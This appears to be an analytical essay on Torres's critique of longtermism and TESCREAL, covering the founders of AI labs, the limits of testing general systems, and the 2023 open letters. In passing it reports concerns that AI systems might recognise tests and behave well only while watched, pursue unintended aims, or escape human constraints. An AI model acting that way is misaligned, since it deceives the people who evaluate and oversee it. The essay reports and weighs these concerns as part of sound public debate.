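Torres had been attacking longtermism for some time before the email came to light. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in *Current Affairs* in July 2021, and in an essay for *Aeon* that autumn, Torres argued that longtermism could lead powerful people to neglect or harm those alive today. One of the main texts Torres cited was a doctoral thesis by Nick Beckstead, who later oversaw tens of millions of dollars in grants to Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

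Beckstead (2013) argues in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that what matters most, from a global perspective, is how our actions affect the path of civilisation over millions of years or more. Even ordinary good deeds have what he calls ripple effects. A doctor who cures a child's blindness also frees the parents' time and helps the child become a more productive worker, who in turn affects other people. Beckstead suggests that these indirect effects may eventually outweigh the benefit to the child.

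In the disputed passage, on page 11 of the thesis, Beckstead applies this reasoning to saving lives. He argues that saving a life in a rich country may have larger ripple effects because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers. He says that by ordinary humanitarian standards, lives in rich and poor countries matter about equally. But other things being equal, he writes, it now seems "more plausible" to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country.

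Torres reads this as support for white supremacy in the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley's sense of a whole system in which white people hold most of the power and resources. Under that definition, the charge doesn't require Beckstead to believe that any race is superior, only that his advice would send still more help to countries that are already rich, many of which became rich partly through colonialism.

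Torres' defenders and critics disagree about how much context changes the passage. Longtermists on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, called Torres' use of it an egregious case of selective quotation. That complaint is too strong for the *Current Affairs* essay, which includes the sentence about ordinary standards and the words "other things being equal". But the essay omits the limits Beckstead places on his whole argument. He says he is discussing only good and bad consequences, leaving aside justice and special obligations. He also has no "great confidence" in his thesis, and writes that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions extend or whether they are good.

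"Other things being equal" also excludes cost, which usually decides where effective altruists give. If saving a life costs a hundred times as much in a rich country, the ripple effects there would have to be over a hundred times as large before a donor should prefer it. The passage therefore does not imply that anyone should move money from Malawi to Switzerland. But Torres is right that it makes the value of saving someone depend partly on their economic productivity, and that a reader who accepted the conclusion without the part about justice could use it to defend existing inequalities.

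### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

The *Current Affairs* essay mostly criticizes Bostrom's calculations. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes that the supercluster has 10^13 stars, that computers around each star perform 10^42 operations per second, and that running a human mind takes 10^17 operations per second. That allows 10^38 simulated lives per century, so each second of delay in settling space loses about 10^29 potential lives.

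Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although the argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Suppose that civilisation will last a billion equally valuable years if it survives the present dangers. Raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% adds 1% of a billion years, or ten million years, to the expected total, so it would be worth a delay of ten million years. Raising it from 50% to 51% would be worth a delay of about 19.6 million years, because a delay loses less expected value when survival is less likely. This is why Bostrom says that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

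Bostrom says the figure holds only "from a utilitarian expected utility point-of-view", which treats people who will never exist as a loss on the same scale as people who die. He also calculates that, for someone who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. That puts it in the same range as poverty and disease. But if people alive today have some chance of living to enjoy a settled galaxy, both speed and safety matter a great deal to them. Torres quotes Bostrom's line that reducing existential risk should be priority "one, two, three, and four" but leaves out its opening words, "For standard utilitarians".

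Torres thinks we should care about people equally whenever they live, including those who will suffer from climate change centuries from now, but sees a fundamental moral difference between saving actual people and bringing new ones into existence. This is the main philosophical disagreement between Torres and longtermists. Beckstead spends a chapter of his thesis arguing that views like Torres's face severe difficulties. Anyone who agrees with Torres can reject longtermism's largest estimates of what is at stake without disputing the astronomy behind them.

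### Could the sums justify atrocity?

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill used a much smaller number of future lives. They calculated that even with "only" 10^14 lives to come, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres asks readers to imagine two buttons, one for each outcome, and finds it appalling that a longtermist would have to toss a coin to choose between them.

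A harsher example, which Torres used in the *Aeon* essay, comes from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works on existential risk. In his scenario, the CIA tells the US president that someone in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity, but nobody knows who the person is or where in Germany they are. With 10^14 future lives at stake, the expected loss is 100 million lives, more than the population of Germany. A president who trusted the arithmetic might decide to destroy the country with nuclear weapons.

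Longtermists can reply that the president's calculation omits the chance that a nuclear attack would start a wider war, and that this chance could easily exceed one in a million. More fundamentally, they can say that calculating which outcome is best does not settle what a person may do. Greaves and MacAskill make a separate argument for a duty to help the far future, and they limit it to choices that violate no serious moral constraint. Torres acknowledges that some longtermists accept such limits, but replies that Bostrom has kept pre-emptive violence and global surveillance as options. Bostrom presented pre-emptive force as a last resort. That is less alarming than Torres' summary, but it would not reassure anyone who expects governments to use force too early.

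Another reply is that the case for reducing existential risk does not need tiny probabilities. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten, and anyone who accepts that estimate has enough reason to act for the sake of people alive today. The theoretical problem, which Beckstead calls "fanaticism", is harder. His simplest assumptions imply that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He found that rejecting this conclusion contradicts other principles that seem obvious, and admitted that he had no solution. He advised continuing to use the inconsistent principles "tastefully". Most longtermists do refuse to act on tiny probabilities of vast rewards, but they have no agreed theory of when to refuse.

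Belfield's reply on the EA Forum, *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, granted that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argued that the newer versions of longtermism from Ord, Greaves and MacAskill avoid them. Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, disputed Torres's essays more broadly. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres answered her line by line, accusing her of getting "almost everything wrong" and pointing out that she was defending her boss. Her employment is a reason to check her quotations carefully, but it does not make them inaccurate.

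### What ancestry can show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Galton also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, partly to study heredity, and epidemiologists who use them to trace the causes of disease are not practising eugenics. If descent from Galton were enough to discredit an idea, it would discredit much of modern statistics. Whether the loss of possible future people is a tragedy is an ethical question, and Huxley's presidency of the British Eugenics Society has no bearing on the answer.

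A belief's history can still weaken the case for it when people hold the belief only because they inherited it. Someone who assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, largely fixed at birth and a good measure of a person's value, should want to know that the early users of IQ tests made the same assumptions and used them to justify sterilisation. That is a reason to look for independent evidence. The history also matters when deciding whom to trust with power. Sterilisations continued for decades after 1945, some in democracies with generous welfare states, so when advocates of enhancement promise that nobody will be coerced, there is good reason to ask for legal safeguards as well.

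## What the critique says about AI labs and warnings of extinction

Torres' 2023 article in Truthdig treated TESCREAL ideas as "no less integral" to the AGI race than profit. Torres' summary of a later Oxford Research Encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, says the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia" and does not mention profit, though a summary has to leave things out. To support the 2023 version, Torres has to show that believers played an important part, while the later version also requires evidence that the race would not have started without them.

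### Founders and funders

The case is easiest to make for DeepMind. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, founded the company in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Hassabis secured money from Peter Thiel at Thiel's California mansion after that year's Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Thiel also gave the institute more than $1.6 million. Elon Musk and Tallinn were also early backers of DeepMind.

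OpenAI was founded in 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy added $30 million in 2017. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reports that Altman has said Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, which raised $704 million within a year, about 71% of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

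These connections are strong evidence that believers helped to start the leading labs, but weaker evidence about why the labs grew so large. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 was more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant. It came just after ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months, which gave investors a commercial reason to fund OpenAI whatever they thought about posthumans.

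Founders' statements have also become harder to interpret. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". A remark like that would have marked the speaker as a singularitarian in 2010, but by 2026 someone with no interest in the movement could say it after watching AI improve for a few years.

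### Other strands in the history of AI

Seth Lazar objected in 2026 that the TESCREAL account "ignores many other strands in the history of AI". The ambition to build a general machine intelligence and the fear of it did not begin with the TESCREAL bundle. The 1955 proposal that gave the field its name already aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thought. Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 that thinking machines would probably surpass humans and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, more than twenty years before Max More co-founded the Extropy Institute.

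Gebru and Torres discuss the 1955 proposal. They say that the field failed to keep its early promises, funding collapsed, and researchers avoided even the term "artificial intelligence" for decades. Goertzel, Legg and a few others then revived the original ambition in the 2000s under a new name. This account answers part of Lazar's objection by explaining why the goal came back through a small group of people who knew each other.

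It doesn't explain why the goal came to look achievable. That happened largely because of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had worked on for decades. Gebru makes this point herself. At the Truthdig event she said that the deep-learning researchers weren't "necessarily in this bundle", and she called what happened at DeepMind and OpenAI a "merger" between them and people who were. Her account is better history than the encyclopedia summary, and in giving it she concedes much of what Lazar says.

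Other critics of the industry give ideology a smaller role. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives a mainly commercial explanation, in which companies such as OpenAI revived the term AGI and later used it for marketing, presenting AGI with little proof as the next step after language models. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves combines the two explanations in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. He argues that venture capitalists benefit from promises too distant for anyone to check, and that longtermism lets them present a risky bet as an ethical duty.

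### Systems with no defined task

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, the part of their paper that people outside the dispute can most easily accept. Engineers who test a product for safety start from what it is for. A team building software to detect a crop disease can state which plants and cameras it must work with, decide how many missed cases are acceptable, and measure the results. A self-driving car that is safe on dry motorways may be dangerous in snow, so its makers have to specify the conditions it is designed for, called the "operational design domain", before a test result means anything.

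Nobody has written such a description for AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the standard AI textbook, describe it as "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". If a system is meant to do anything anywhere, testers cannot list the conditions it must handle, and they have no basis for calling any use of it a misuse. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped". In a passage that Jaiswal quotes, they argue that nobody can design proper tests for what these systems "should and should not be used for". On this argument, a company that promises safe AGI could never certify that its system is safe.

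Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in November 2022. Meta advertised it as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Testers could not have checked "and more" in advance because it named no specific task. Users soon got the model to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

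Gebru's earlier research with Buolamwini is perhaps a better illustration. The face-analysis products they studied had a defined task, classifying a face as male or female, so even as outsiders they could count the mistakes, compare the error rates for different groups, and prove that the products were unfair.

This argument about testing does not depend on the link to eugenics. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without appealing to that history in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six "traps" that the goal of AGI creates. One is "generality debt", in which researchers use the word "general" to put off deciding what a system should do. Another is the "goal lottery", in which a goal wins support because of incentives or luck rather than its merits. They recommend more specific engineering goals. They cite Gebru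 and Torres as participants in the dispute over the motives behind AGI, but a reader can accept the recommendation while rejecting everything Gebru and Torres say about those motives. The two papers are not entirely independent, because Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2025 paper, led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru.

Some AI safety researchers have also written about the limits of testing. In *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) urged governments to prepare for AI systems that "cannot be safely tested", though their reason differs from the critique's. A system good at long-term planning might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, while a test realistic enough to fool it might let it do real harm. Gebru has described Bengio as being in "full-blown Doomer mode", but their views on the limits of testing are close.

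The argument applies to some definitions of AGI better than to others. Testers could turn OpenAI's definition into a long list of occupations and examine a system on each, but they could not do the same with a definition that covers "any environment". Blili-Hamelin and two co-authors warned in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as "more homogenous and congruent than it actually is".

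A company can also restrict how a general system is used instead of building a narrower one. It might build a translation service on a general model, test the translations, and sell the service only for translation. This works as long as the company controls what customers do with the service, so it fails for a chatbot that people can use for whatever they like.

The leading labs mostly test for particular catastrophes instead of particular tasks. Evaluators ask, for instance, whether a model could cause a disaster by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluation group, examined one such assessment in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right,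 but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

In its review, METR said something useful about the safety of a general system, which counts against the strongest reading of Gebru and Torres, that nobody can. But METR gave a best guess, well short of the certificate an engineer would want for a bridge, and a judgement based on a model's limited abilities gets weaker as models become more capable. The review also covered only one kind of danger, so a model could pass such a review and still discriminate against job applicants.

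### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs refused. The letter also called for outside audits, watermarks on AI-generated material and liability for harm caused by AI. To support the claim that AI poses profound risks, it cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper on language models that had led to Gebru's departure from Google.

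Gebru and the paper's other listed authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied within days. They agreed with some of the recommendations, including the watermarks, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said the harm came from companies exploiting workers, taking people's data, filling the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power. They wanted regulators to require transparency about training data and to hold the builders of AI systems responsible. Gebru later cited other harms, including the use of AI against refugees at borders and false accusations based on face recognition.

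No major lab paused. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that Musk announced his AI company, xAI, the day after the letter. He actually announced it in July, but he had registered it in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, which supports her point better than the date she gave. In her view, Musk predicts an apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading company. He warned of catastrophe when Google bought DeepMind and again when Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and each time he then helped to found a competitor.

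On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit to which Open Philanthropy had given $5.16 million, published one sentence urging the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI (Altman), Google DeepMind (Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). The signatories did not commit to any particular policy, so an executive could sign without changing anything at work. Gebru and Torres have this sort of thing in mind when they write that companies use the language of safety "to evade accountability".

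### Distraction

Critics most often charge that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harm that is already happening. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that while people debate whether a future AGI might eliminate humanity, they are not discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. Gebru points to the Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, some for as little as $1.32 an hour. One said he had lost his family because of five months of similar work.

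Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how worried they were about various AI risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harm. In every group, participants worried more about immediate risks than existential ones.

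This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. It does not settle the question for institutions, where budgets and legislators' time are limited, and much of Gebru's complaint is about institutions. Silva's count of conference papers, in which safety research overtook ethics research, doesn't settle it either, because the safety papers may have been paid for with new money that ethics researchers would never have received.

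In the one documented case of money going elsewhere, investors were swayed by claims about what large AI models could do, not by warnings of extinction. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. In fact, the large models performed poorly in those languages.

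### Hype

Critics also say that warnings of extinction are a form of advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Gebru points to a tool that OpenAI released for detecting text written by ChatGPT. Such tools led to false accusations of cheating against students, and OpenAI withdrew its own with little publicity, though it had promoted its other systems heavily. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, because the concept is vague enough to survive any failed prediction.

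Much of this is now out of date. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Four years earlier, "solve math problems" had been one of the empty boasts about Galactica. Anyone who still explains companies' talk of powerful systems as pure salesmanship has to account for this proof.

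The proof does not refute all of Gebru's complaint. In October 2026 she told Democracy Now! that executives should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", and a system can be both brilliant and unreliable. Mathematicians did not have to trust Claude, because Lean checked the result, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug has no equivalent check. A proof about prime numbers also does not show that AI will escape human control, though it makes it harder to dismiss that possibility by arguing that the systems are not capable of much.

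### Regulatory capture

In that interview, Gebru accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of regulatory capture. She said that they market their systems as "all-knowing" while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation", so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. The reasoning is roughly that if AI is an unprecedented danger, ordinary agencies for labour, consumer protection and copyright seem unable to handle it, and governments turn for advice to the few companies that understand the technology. Those companies then help write new rules that are acceptable to them. Gebru answers that a firm that takes data without consent or underpays its workers is behaving like "a normal corporation", and normal agencies can regulate it now.

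She has some evidence. In 2023 Altman asked the US Congress to regulate AI, and soon afterwards said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the rules being drafted there. Hanna argues in *The Myth of AGI* that promises of AGI also help politicians who want less regulation, and links those promises to limits on AI regulation that the House of Representatives included in a 2025 funding bill. Companies and their allies have tried to shape the law, as large industries usually do, but the Senate removed those limits by 99 votes to 1.

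Gebru's charge is hard to reconcile with Torres' account of the labs. If Altman and Amodei believe they are pursuing a cosmic mission, their warnings are probably sincere, even if self-serving. If the warnings are a sales technique, an ideology is less necessary to explain them. Each explanation could be true of different people, or of one person at different times, and people easily believe what is profitable to them. But a critic cannot treat the same statement as proof of sincere belief when explaining why a lab exists and as proof of cynicism when explaining its lobbying.

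### Warnings from outside the bundle

Torres wrote in 2023 that the TESCREAL ideologies explain the fear of extinction as well as the race to build AGI. That was more plausible when most of the people warning of extinction were longtermists or Rationalists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the first who didn't easily fit this explanation. Gebru says that neither had belonged to the TESCREAL bundle, and suggests that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark. Hinton said he changed his because the models had become capable much sooner than he expected.

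Warnings now also come from people far removed from the AI labs. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Sanders has spent his career attacking billionaires, and the bill would make the industry's main goal illegal, so it is unlikely to be an attempt by the industry to capture its regulator. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, complained in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. The same month *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human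 survival.

Torres could answer that Sanders and *Qiushi* have borrowed an idea that longtermists spent twenty years promoting. That may well be true, but people can accept an argument without sharing the motives of those who first made it, and they can object to the death of everyone now alive without caring about 10^58 digital people.

Torres, who has rejected longtermism but still supports a moratorium on AI research, is another example. Brennan asks how Torres would enforce the moratorium, which is an awkward question because Torres has attacked Yudkowsky for his answer to it. In a 2023 *TIME* article, Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large training runs and said countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules, even at some risk of nuclear war. Torres calls this the "dark side of TESCREALism" and blames the longtermist view that protecting the far future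 justifies almost any sacrifice.

Torres can consistently want the ban and reject the bombing, just as most people who support arms control don't want to invade every country that violates a treaty. Governments could enforce the ban through domestic law, inspections, export controls on chips and trade sanctions, but each of these has gaps. A law like the one Sanders proposes would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, and sanctions have not stopped every country that wanted nuclear weapons. Anyone who supports a worldwide moratorium but rules out force has to accept that a determined state might build the system anyway.
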